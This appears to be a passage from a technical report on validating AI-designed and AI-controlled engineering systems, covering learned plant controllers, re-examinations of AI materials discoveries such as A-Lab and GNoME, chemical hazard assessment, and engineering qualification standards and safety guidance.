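In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers work together to run a unit that uses a liquid called an amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator and introduced them in three phases, and the plant kept its existing safety functions.

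Yokogawa initially reported reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in power use, along with much less manual work for operators. Detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement, which does not explain how the companies made the comparison. The project shows that a second large operator was willing to use the method, but the savings are less well established than those in the building trials.

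These plants can shut down if the controller fails, but on a submarine a shutdown can itself be dangerous. If a nuclear submarine loses a coolant pump, its protection system may stop the reactor and leave the vessel short of power. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (2026), studied an alternative in simulation. Without the pump, rising warm water and sinking cool water can still carry away a limited amount of heat, but this flow changes when the submarine tilts.

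The researchers' simplified model has two loops of pipe, each with four heaters that stand in for the reactor. At every step, the controller earned one point for each heater that was on and lost many points if the water was too hot. It learned to keep the temperature below the limit at different angles, and it turned off more heaters when the researchers simulated a fault in a heat exchanger.

The researchers also fed the controller false temperatures, chosen to make its decision as uncertain as possible. It had trained with errors of up to 1°C, but after an initial period it kept the water below the limit even with errors of 4°C. With larger errors, the water overheated.

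To understand the controller, Montana and colleagues trained a decision tree, a set of simple if-then rules, to imitate it. The tree matched up to 97 percent of the controller's choices and exposed a disturbing rule, which was to turn on all the heaters if one loop was much hotter than the other. They consider this arguably harmless because the physics in their model prevents such a large temperature difference. But a broken sensor could falsely report one. Ordinary test runs would never have triggered the rule, but an engineer who knew about it could block it.

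### A scheduler that people can read

Google's computing clusters provide a case in which people could read the whole policy before using it. A program called Borg assigns jobs to machines, and each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to rank the machines and produced a formula of a few lines, which Google DeepMind published:

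score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score, although Borg also considers other goals.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The formula ranks A higher. On B, the job would leave only 2 processors and 72 gigabytes of memory, much of which might then be stranded. An engineer can see from the formula that it gives higher scores to machines with plenty of room and to jobs that use both resources in equal proportion.

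Google first scored candidates in a simulator that used past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After Google introduced the formula everywhere, measurements matched the simulator's results. According to Google, the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 the formula had been in use for more than a year, and Google Cloud repeated the figure in December 2025.

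Google DeepMind says it chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, because the code performed better. It says the code was also easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, which it calls essential for such an important system. So Google did not have to sacrifice performance for readability here, though the paper gives no figures for deep reinforcement learning. A two-input formula may also be enough to rank machines but not to run a distillation column.

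The hazard was also small because the formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

### What a clean record can show

A controller that has never failed may still fail too often. Suppose it has a probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, which for large n is approximately

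upper bound on p = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

In the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, no operator had to take over. If the days were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the takeover rate is about 3/35, or 8.6 percent per day. A controller that needed a takeover once every 12 days on average would still have had about a 5 percent chance of completing the trial without one. Counting the 3,360 quarter-hours instead of the days doesn't tighten the bound, because 3/3,360 per quarter-hour is also about one takeover every 12 days.

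After four years without a failure, the bound falls to 0.75 failures per year, or one every 16 months. That rate may be acceptable if a failure means an hour of manual control, but not if it means an explosion. To show from the record alone that serious accidents happen less than once in 1,000 years, the owners would need 3,000 years without one.

The trip system makes the problem manageable. Suppose it fails to act one time in 100 when it is needed, and that its failures are independent of the controller's. The controller could then push the column to the trip point once every 10 years and still cause an accident only once in 1,000 years. Thirty years without a trip would be enough to show that the controller reaches the trip point no more often than that, and those years could be added up across many similar columns. Even the existing four-year record would be enough to show that accidents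 happen no more than about once in 133 years. Engineers can also test a trip system by triggering it on purpose, and functional safety standards specify how reliable it must be.

These calculations assume that the future will resemble the record. If a certain pump fails once in 10 years on average, there is about a two in three chance that a four-year record contains no such failure. A controller that would mishandle every such failure could therefore still have a perfect record. Another year without a failure would reveal little about how the controller handles one, so engineers have to create the event in a simulator, as Montana and colleagues did with the heat exchanger.

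The operating record must also come from the controller now in use. ENEOS kept the same model after its maintenance shutdown, so the earlier months still provided some evidence about it. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day, so three months of operation tested the training method and its safeguards more than any one set of networks. A hundred buildings running the same software would collect evidence faster, but a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day.

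Operators can learn sooner by counting smaller events, such as the controller hitting a limit or handing control back to the ordinary rules. If these happen once a month, a year is long enough to notice an increase. An increase would give engineers a reason to investigate while the other layers were still working, though it would not prove that an accident was near.

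## Published discoveries re-examined: AI-found materials

A newly predicted material has no track record, unlike a plant controller, which builds one up as it runs. Its discoverers usually claim that it can exist and that nobody has made it before, and other chemists can check both claims against published data. They have done so for several prominent AI discoveries since 2023. Many of the crystals turned out to be identical or very similar to known ones. Hazard is harder to check because the searches mostly did not score it.

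### Prediction, synthesis and identification

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. To predict a new one, a program proposes an arrangement of atoms and estimates its energy, usually with density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave. The program then compares this energy with that of competing compounds. If a mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy, the proposed crystal will tend to break down into that mixture.

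Suppose a candidate AB has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and its competitors are A₃B at −0.80 and AB₃ at −1.10. An equal mixture of the competitors has the same composition as AB and averages −0.95 eV. AB is 0.05 eV lower, so it should be stable. Chemists call the lowest energies available at each composition the convex hull. A crystal above the hull should eventually decompose, though this can take a very long time, as it does for diamond.

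Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* that many materials on the calculated convex hull are hard to make, while some above it occur in nature. The calculation can be wrong, and it describes a crystal at absolute zero rather than at the high temperatures of a furnace.

A chemist or robot typically makes the crystal by mixing powders and heating them, which may produce several compounds at once. X-ray diffraction helps to identify the compounds, because each crystal structure scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, giving a pattern of peaks. Software adjusts a model of the suspected compounds until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match doesn't prove the model is right, because different structures can have nearly identical patterns. X-rays scatter from electrons, so they barely distinguish tin, with 50 electrons per atom,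 from antimony, with 51.

### Why order can be an illusion

In many crystals, two elements share one kind of position at random. Chemists call these crystals disordered, even though the positions form a regular pattern. Jakob and colleagues found some disorder in 47 percent of about 220,000 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of structures determined by experiment. But Peng and Zhong (2026) explain in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* that standard calculations need a definite atom at every position. Prediction programs therefore tend to propose ordered crystals, which can look like new compounds even when chemists already know the disordered version.

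Heat favors disorder. The standard formula for random mixing, which Peng and Zhong give in a more general form, shows by how much. When two elements share positions equally, mixing lowers the free energy, which determines the stable form at a given temperature, by

k × T × ln 2 per shared position

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C this is about 0.076 eV. The compound MgTi₂NiO₆ has ten atoms in its formula, and two of them, magnesium and nickel, can trade places. Averaged over all ten, the benefit of disorder is about 0.015 eV per atom. The ordered form is more stable in the furnace only if ordering saves more energy than that. At absolute zero the benefit vanishes, so even a tiny saving makes the ordered crystal look stable. Cooling the sample may not restore the order, because atoms in a cold solid can hardly move.

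A program can therefore predict a new ordered crystal, and a laboratory can make the known disordered one and mistake it for the prediction.

### A-Lab: 41 compounds from 58 targets

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reports that A-Lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, an open database of calculated crystals, and were predicted to be stable or nearly stable, lying on the convex hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. Programs trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperature. Robots mixed, heated and X-rayed the powders, and other programs interpreted the diffraction patterns. If the target made up less than half of the product,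 A-Lab tried another recipe.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly soon after the A-Lab results were published, then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton for a full analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found problems among the 36 products that A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes, and some products had more than one.

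| Problem | Products, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, though a disordered version was known | 24 |
| Very poor match between calculated and measured X-ray patterns | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correct compound, but already in the literature | 3 |

MgTi₂NiO₆ was one of the 24. Leeman and colleagues could explain its pattern with a known disordered crystal and a little nickel oxide. The ordered and disordered forms differ only slightly in the heights of their peaks, so the data could not rule out the ordered form, but they did not support it either. For an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees and so missed the distinguishing peak, expected at 9.3 degrees. Five other products were related to Naples yellow, a lead-antimony pigment used in ancient Egypt.

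The critics accepted that A-Lab had made three of its targets. Other researchers had reported those compounds between 2021 and 2023, so they were not discoveries. But Google DeepMind, which helped choose the targets, had trained its own prediction system on a 2021 copy of the ICSD, so the three are fair evidence that prediction can work.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already responded to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could analyze the samples better. He wrote that his team aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

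Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* reports that a formal correction followed in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound that was in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes from 57 targets. After reanalyzing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

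The two sides disagree so widely partly because they define success differently. A-Lab's developers count a disordered version of the target as a success if it has the right composition and the same basic structure. The critics count it as a known compound and a failed prediction. Both could be right about a product like MgTi₂NiO₆. The two sides also disagree about how well the data fit. Leeman and colleagues thought half of the 36 patterns they examined fitted too poorly to be relied on, while A-Lab's developers maintain in their correction that each of their 36 confirmed patterns fits well only if the target is present. Measuring the chemical composition of purer samples would help to settle this, and several chemical societies already expect such measurements for new materials.

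Re-examination did not support the claim that A-Lab had discovered dozens of materials. There is reasonable support for the more modest claim that robots can often make a compound of the intended composition without help, though only 30 percent of the 353 recipes worked. A-Lab's software searched the pattern for the target. Other laboratories could avoid this weakness by also checking whether known compounds would explain the pattern equally well, as Leeman and colleagues recommend. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group has since published a method that sends ambiguous results to a human expert.

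### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

On the same day as the A-Lab paper, Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 381,000 of them on the convex hull. The figure was impressive for 2023, but it was a count of calculated crystals rather than materials anyone had made.

The collection contains an unusually large number of crystals with low symmetry. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (Song, Law and Cheng, 2026) attributes this to artificial ordering of similar elements, such as zirconium and hafnium. According to Jakob and colleagues, the elements that randomly share a position in the ICSD are mostly similar ones like these, so real samples of such crystals may well be disordered.

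Jakob and colleagues trained a classifier on the ICSD to predict from a compound's composition whether it will be disordered. It estimates that 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's crystals would be disordered, compared with 39 to 47 percent of the Materials Project's purely calculated ones. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) compared a large sample of GNoME structures with experimental records and found a known disordered parent for only 0.73 percent. That figure is a lower bound, because much of the relevant chemistry remains unexplored by experiment.

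The two estimates are compatible, because a crystal that turns out to be disordered can still be one that nobody has made before. Many of GNoME's compositions may therefore be new materials, but with a different structure than predicted and possibly different properties. Jakob and colleagues still consider such databases invaluable, partly because calculations on an ordered crystal can give a rough idea of how the disordered one behaves.

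### Materials that work for the wrong reason

MatterGen, a Microsoft system, generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers synthesized the predicted compound TaCr₂O₆ and obtained a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2026) shows in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that this version has the same structure as a tantalum-chromium oxide first described in 1971, with slightly different proportions of the metals. The older compound was in MatterGen's own reference data, but the automatic novelty check missed it. It is also slightly harder to compress, and the developers had wanted a material that resists compression. Juelsholt could not match any other published MatterGen compound to a known one, except for some iron oxides that the developers had acknowledged were probably disordered.

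*Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (Prakash, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. A generative model generated 200,000 crystals, and successive filters reduced them to 773 with a calculated critical temperature above 5 kelvin. The researchers made 18. Nine were superconducting, but all at lower temperatures than predicted. One had a predicted critical temperature of 19.6 kelvin and a measured one of 9.7. X-rays showed that the predicted structures had generally not formed. Most of the samples were disordered alloys or mixtures of simple compounds, and several resembled known superconductors.

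A researcher who measured only superconductivity would have counted nine correct predictions. The alloys can still be used as superconductors, but the model's other predictions, such as those about strength, are for crystals that are not present.

### How far do generators stray from known crystals?

Even a correctly predicted crystal may be a small variation on a known one. In *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, Negishi and Walsh (2026) took 10,000 crystals from each of five generative models and kept those that were chemically plausible and close to stable. They checked whether each remaining crystal duplicated one in the training data or could be reached by swapping elements in a training crystal and letting the atoms settle.

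| Source of crystals | Duplicate (%) | Reachable by swapping elements (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5 | 60.6 | 18.9 |
| WyckoffTransformer | 26.6 | 59.7 | 13.7 |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3 | 80.3 | 11.4 |
| Crystalite | 29.6 | 60.5 | 9.9 |
| DiffCSP++ | 28.7 | 63.0 | 8.3 |
| Database crystals held back from training | 5.4 | 88.4 | 6.2 |

Between 81 and 92 percent of the generated crystals were duplicates or substitutions, as were about 94 percent of the database crystals (last row). Chemists have long found compounds by swapping elements, and a swap can produce a very useful material. By this measure, the generated crystals were slightly more novel than those in the database, but the novelty was concentrated in crystals of low symmetry. All of MatterGen's cubic crystals, the most symmetrical kind, were duplicates or substitutions, even though the training data covered less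 than 5 percent of the possible cubic arrangements that Negishi and Walsh counted.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, tested whether AI generators could find a new type of structure known to exist. They had already made two compounds of nickel and tin in the lab, one with gadolinium and one with lutetium, whose structure stacks layers from two known families in a new way. Given only the formulas, MatterGen produced no match in 10,000 attempts per compound. DiffCSP++ was also given the correct symmetry and the kinds of positions the atoms occupy, but still produced only loose matches, 6 for one compound and 13 for the other.

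Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models could never find the structure. The evidence also covers only one structure type, which has an unusually large repeating unit. Still, energy calculations put both compounds on or very near the convex hull, so the usual stability test would have accepted them if a generator had proposed them. A generator trained on known crystals rarely proposes anything its training data make improbable, however good the proposal would be, so it limits a search much as a quantilizer's base distribution does.

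Errors in the data can also mislead an AI system. An earlier study had assigned the lutetium compound the wrong structure, and the Materials Project lists several related compounds with the same mistake.

### Hazards outside the score

These searches scored stability and sometimes a useful property such as hardness, but not toxicity or persistence, which is how long a substance lasts in the environment. A material could therefore perform as predicted and still poison the people who make it.

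Some teams filter their candidates for safety before making them. A-Lab's developers excluded radioactive elements, as well as mercury and arsenic because they are toxic. They also excluded anything likely to react with air, because the robots handle samples in the open. They did not exclude lead, and six of the 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined were supposed to contain it. Dairaghi describes another team that removed compounds with rare or toxic elements before choosing six to make.

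A list of banned elements is a crude filter because the danger also depends on whether the element can get out of the solid. Patients swallow barium sulfate before some X-ray examinations, and it passes through them because it hardly dissolves. Barium carbonate, however, dissolves in stomach acid and has been used as rat poison. Screening for barium alone would therefore either reject a useful medical product or allow a poison.

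A mistaken claim of novelty can be good news for safety, because the material's hazards may already be known. If one of A-Lab's lead-containing compounds is really a variety of Naples yellow, people have centuries of experience with similar pigments and know to treat it as a lead hazard. They would have no such experience with a truly new compound.

### Assessing a substance with no record

US law does not require a standard set of safety tests before a company applies to make a new chemical. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as Congress amended it in 2016, the company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before commercial production begins and submit the safety data it already has. The agency must then decide whether the chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk. If it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order restricting the chemical,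 and it can use that order to require tests.

The EU's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, ties testing to quantity. Companies generally have to register any substance they make or import at one tonne a year or more, and the required information increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A very toxic material produced in small amounts may therefore need fewer tests than a mild one produced in large amounts.

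Both laws largely exempt small-scale research. A-Lab makes a few grams of each compound, so regulators would not normally assess one until a company wanted to produce it in quantity. Until then, the laboratory has to protect its staff from substances that nobody has tested.

When test results are missing, assessors look for analogues, which are similar substances with known effects. For a lead-antimony oxide, they would start with other lead compounds and ask how much lead dissolves in water or stomach acid. The inference is strong if several close analogues behave alike. It is weaker when the nearest analogue is less similar, because more of the differences could matter. For a material with an unfamiliar structure, assessors may know what its elements do in the body but not how quickly the crystal would release them.

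Assessors also use computer models that estimate toxicity from a molecule's structure. These models are trained on molecules that toxicologists have already tested, using features such as size and how readily the molecule dissolves in fat. Each model has an applicability domain, the range of inputs for which its error has been established. Suppose the training data contain only small molecules that dissolve in fat and large ones that dissolve in water. A large molecule that dissolves in fat is within the range of each feature, but the training data contain no molecule with that combination. A sound check therefore includes searching the training data for similar molecules as well as checking the range of each feature. Under REACH, a model's prediction can replace a test only if the substance lies within the domain.

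Most of these models cover organic molecules, so a new inorganic crystal usually falls outside their domain. Standard tests of whether bacteria can break down a substance do not help either, because metals do not biodegrade.

A hypothetical example shows how much stricter a safety limit can become when a molecule falls outside a model's domain. Suppose a model predicts that a substance becomes toxic at a dose of 90 milligrams, and its predictions for familiar molecules are typically wrong by a factor of 3. An assessor who allows for twice that error on a logarithmic scale divides by 3 × 3 and treats 10 milligrams as the possible toxic dose. If the typical error for unfamiliar molecules is a factor of 30, the assessor has to divide the same prediction by 900, which gives 0.1 milligrams, a limit a hundred times stricter. In practice, nobody may know that the factor is 30, because measuring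 it requires tests on unfamiliar molecules.

Jakob and colleagues' disorder classifier correctly classified 90 percent of the crystals held back from its training, which came from the same database. But GNoME's compositions are mostly unlike those in that database, and the researchers warn that their estimate for GNoME is significantly uncertain. In two small checks on unfamiliar compounds, the classifier flagged 9 of 10 GNoME crystals that other chemists had judged to be disordered, but only 16 of 23 A-Lab products with known disordered versions. These checks are too small to give a reliable error rate, and they included no ordered crystals, so they can't be used to measure how often the classifier wrongly flags ordered crystals as disordered.

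A model can at least be designed to abstain when it lacks the data to judge. Song and colleagues used AI agents to find eight rules that separate plausible from implausible crystals. If data that a rule needs are missing for a structure, such as a tabulated size for one of its ions, their program returns no verdict instead of letting the structure pass.

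## Standards and practitioner studies: how engineers qualify what has no track record

Engineers who must approve a valve, a structure or a control system with no track record start by asking which parts of it are new, much as toxicologists who have no test results for a substance look for similar substances with known effects. Their industries have written this practice into procedures. These are good evidence of what regulators and buyers accept as sufficient, but weaker evidence that it is sufficient, because a committee can agree on a procedure without measuring how many failures it prevents.

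### Rating what is new

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, publishes a widely used procedure, DNV-RP-A203. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, DNV developed it because suppliers could no longer rely on well-known standards to show their products were good enough. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, accepts the procedure as a way to meet the legal requirements for new technology.

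The procedure applies to some existing technology as well as to inventions. Havtil counts a known product as new technology if a company uses it in a new way, and DNV's *Qualification of New Technology* (2011) includes proven components assembled in a novel way.

Engineers first divide the equipment into elements, such as its material, its shape and the way a factory makes it. They rate each element on how much of a record the technology has and on how well they know the conditions of use. The two ratings together give a class from 1 to 4:

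| Conditions of use | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Class 1 means no new technical uncertainties, and class 4 means demanding new challenges. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship key lessons learned*, an account of a Norwegian carbon capture project, explains that every class except class 1 requires qualification.

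For everything else, the engineers write down what the element must do and under what conditions. They list the ways it could fail, plan a calculation, test or trial for each serious risk, and compare the results with the requirements. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Qualification of new technology and barrier elements for use in P&A* (2022), a guide for companies that seal old wells, recommends using the novelty rating to focus effort where the uncertainty is greatest. A higher rating calls for more work, but the list of possible failures determines which tests the engineers run.

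The carbon capture project shows how strictly engineers may apply these rules. Fortum Oslo Varme, which burns waste to produce energy, chose a Shell process that already worked at a power plant in Canada. The Canadian plant had different exhaust gas and looser emission limits, so the company built a pilot plant to test the process on its own exhaust. Heidelberg Materials wanted a similar process for a cement plant and had its supplier run a test unit for about 7,400 hours. The companies needed to know both how much carbon dioxide the process would capture and whether its solvent would release substances that might cause cancer, a hazard that a test of capture alone would have missed.

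The procedure also restricts what counts as experience. CCS Norway reports that engineers should use only documented knowledge that they can trace and examine. Under this rule, a company outside Google could not count Google's private results as experience when deciding whether to use AlphaChip.

### Classifying a machine-designed part

A hydraulic manifold is a metal block with channels that carry pressurized oil to several valves. Usually the block is solid and the channels are straight drilled holes. Suppose an optimizer proposes a much lighter manifold with curved channels held together by thin struts, which a laser has to build up in layers from steel powder. An offshore platform would use it with the same oil, at the same pressure and temperature, as the old manifold.

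| Element | Technology | Conditions of use | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel alloy | Proven | Known | 1 |
| Laser printing | Limited field history | Known | 2 |
| Curved channels and thin struts | New or unproven | Known | 3 |

The engineers can use ordinary calculations for the alloy's basic properties. They can consult DNV GL's *DNVGL CG 0197* (2019), a guideline on approving 3D-printed parts for ships, about the printing. Most of the work concerns the shape. Loose powder left in a curved channel could jam a valve, and repeated changes in pressure could crack a strut. The engineers might scan the channels for powder, then repeatedly raise and lower the pressure in several manifolds until they break.

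If the company later wanted to use the manifold on the seabed, where it had little experience, every class would rise by one. The shape would then be in class 4, even though the manifold had not changed.

The optimizer plays no part in this classification. An engineer who had sketched the same manifold by hand would get the same classes.

### Designed by AI, or running AI?

An AI may have found a design without any AI running in the finished product, but people often discuss both uses together as "AI in engineering".

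| Example | Did a machine find the design? | Does a learned model run during use? |
|---|---|---|
| The printed manifold | Yes | No |
| AlphaEvolve's formula for ranking machines in Google's clusters | Yes | No |
| The learned controller on the distillation column at Yokkaichi | Yes | Yes |
| A braking system designed by engineers, with a learned pedestrian detector | No | Yes |

Engineers can cut a manifold open to inspect it, and an identical one will respond to the same pressure in the same way. A learned model, such as a pedestrian detector, may also be fixed after training, but its behavior depends on inputs that nobody can list in advance. Engineers therefore need quite different evidence to justify using each one.

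### Should certifiers care who designed it?

There is a good argument for certifying a finished design without asking where it came from. Whether a manifold leaks under pressure does not depend on who designed it. Chip sign-off already works this way, and engineers have used optimization software for decades. A separate rule for AI designs would also be hard to enforce, since a company would have to work out which features the software had suggested.

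The usual reply is that engineering codes record past failures. Engineers often add a test to a code after something has broken, so the tests are best at catching the failures of familiar designs. A familiar design has also survived years of use, which can reveal problems the tests miss, while a new design may have passed only the tests.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, flew higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure. British rules required the cabin to withstand twice its working pressure, and de Havilland designed it for two and a half times. In 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, one after about 1,300 flights and the other after about 900, killing 56 people. Each flight had stretched the cabin and let it relax, and cracks had grown from highly stressed points until the metal tore.

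De Havilland knew about metal fatigue but expected the extra strength to protect against it. The company had run a fatigue test, in which a section of cabin lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. But it had previously used the same section for strength tests at much higher pressures, which had permanently stretched the metal at the most stressed points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. After the accidents, investigators repeatedly pressurized a Comet in a water tank, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

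People designed the Comet, so its failure supports caution about new designs in general rather than AI designs in particular. Technology qualification partly addresses the problem, because engineers build the tests around possible failures instead of using a fixed list of tests. DNV (2019) says the current edition is meant to ensure that the failure modes and qualification activities are relevant and complete. But nobody can be certain that a list of failure modes is complete, and de Havilland's test was misleading even though fatigue was on the list.

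An optimizer gives certifiers some additional things to check. A solid manifold can survive a worker standing on it, although nobody designed it for that. An optimizer scored only on weight and oil pressure may remove the metal that supports the worker. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) warn about such requirements, which seem too obvious to write down. They also argue that biases in AI systems could be more dangerous than those of human design teams because they are global and systematic. If a hundred companies use the same design software, one blind spot could affect all their products.

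Certifiers should judge an AI-found solution itself, but also find out how the search scored it, so they can choose a test the search did not use.

### Why safety engineering does not transfer directly

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers how to build a safe system that contains a machine-learning model. A committee of US experts examined uses such as automated cars, medical robots and power grids, using what was known by the end of 2024.

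The committee compares an image classifier that is right 97 percent of the time with a common target for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times the target. The comparison is loose, because a mistake about one picture need not cause an accident, and classifiers may improve. But even a classifier that was right 99.99 percent of the time would have an error rate 100,000 times the target.

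Engineers often meet strict targets with imperfect parts by adding backups. If six detectors each missed 3 percent of pedestrians, and their mistakes were independent, all six would miss the same pedestrian less than once in a billion times. But if the detectors were all cameras, fog would affect all six at once. The committee suggests adding different kinds of sensors, such as radar, and designing components that report their own uncertainty. A car that can't identify an object ahead could then slow down until it gets a better view.

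Even with a backup, engineers still have to check the learned component. An engineer normally writes down what a component must do, then checks that it does so. The specification for a learned component is its training data, which can't include every possible input. One system meant to distinguish bears from dogs treated snow in the background as a sign of a bear. Training usually reduces the average error, so it may also improve a model's results on common cases while making them worse on rare ones. Engineers can't yet prove much about very large networks, so they have to rely on tests.

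Traditional safety engineering guarantees a system's safety only under stated conditions. If a car is safe only on freeways in good weather, something has to detect fog. If that detector is a learned model, it will sometimes be wrong.

Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder still. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network may represent it as familiar and raise no alarm. Engineers can test a novelty detector on unusual objects left out of its training, but they can't check before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones it will encounter in use. Estimates of the share of failures a test catches have the same weakness when they are based on known failures.

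The committee proposes dividing the expected conditions into scenarios, each with its own accuracy target, so that bad results on rare cases aren't obscured by good results on easy ones. A separate team should collect the test data. After deployment, engineers should look for new cases and retrain the model on them. Retraining improves the model but makes its earlier record less relevant, as with BCOOLER's daily updates.

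The National Academies committee does not ask for zero risk. It notes in its background chapter that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation, and that the Wright brothers accepted more danger than passengers would today. But they were risking mainly their own lives, whereas a faulty pedestrian detector endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

### Functional safety guidance on AI

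Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with protective functions, such as the trip that shuts down an overfull distillation column. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI carries out part of the safety function.
- A conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers use AI to design and develop a safety function.

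The controller at Yokkaichi is an example of the second use, since the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed in place. A learned model that decided when to trip the column would be an example of the first. It would need much stronger evidence because the plant would rely on it for protection.

The 2024 document is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification to succeed it, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1, subtitled "Requirements", entered the work program in May 2024. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on April 11, 2026, though a draft at that stage can still change considerably.

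According to BSI, the British standards body, the new series covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. During verification, AI could help engineers find failures they would have missed. But if the same model designs a function and checks it, a mistaken assumption in the model could affect both steps.

### Advice for plants and public utilities

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more direct advice, though following it is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies, and the nine together represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and power grids.

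The agencies advise owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before trying AI. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise owners to test an AI system away from the working plant first, then on more realistic equipment, and to decide in advance how poorly it must perform before the plant returns to conventional control.

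The advice is stricter about AI that controls equipment than about AI that makes recommendations. CISA and the other agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval works when the process is slow enough, as at Yokkaichi, where operators used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes. The plasma controller at TCV sent 10,000 sets of commands a second, which is too fast for a person to approve, so a process like that needs an automatic guard.

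The controller at Yokkaichi has run for more than four years without an operator approving each command, so the agencies' advice is more cautious than the best industrial experience seems to require. That caution is reasonable because the guidance also has to suit a small waterworks with no AI specialists, and because the agencies have to consider deliberate attacks, which a good operating record may not cover.

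Operators who rely on AI and rarely run a plant by hand may also lose the skill to take over from it, so the agencies recommend training them to check AI outputs against other instruments and their own senses. These principles apply only to systems with an AI component, so they would not cover a printed manifold, even if an optimizer had designed every channel.

### How well do engineers judge AI designs?

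All of these procedures depend on people to imagine failures and interpret the results. Göpfert and colleagues expect AI design systems to make fewer errors as they improve, but they also expect people to check the designs less carefully. Their article is a perspective and does not measure this effect, but a hypothetical example shows why it matters. If 10 in 100 designs are faulty and reviewers catch 90 percent of the faulty ones, one gets through. If a better system produces only 2 faulty designs in 100 but reviewers have relaxed and catch half, one still gets through, so the products are no safer.

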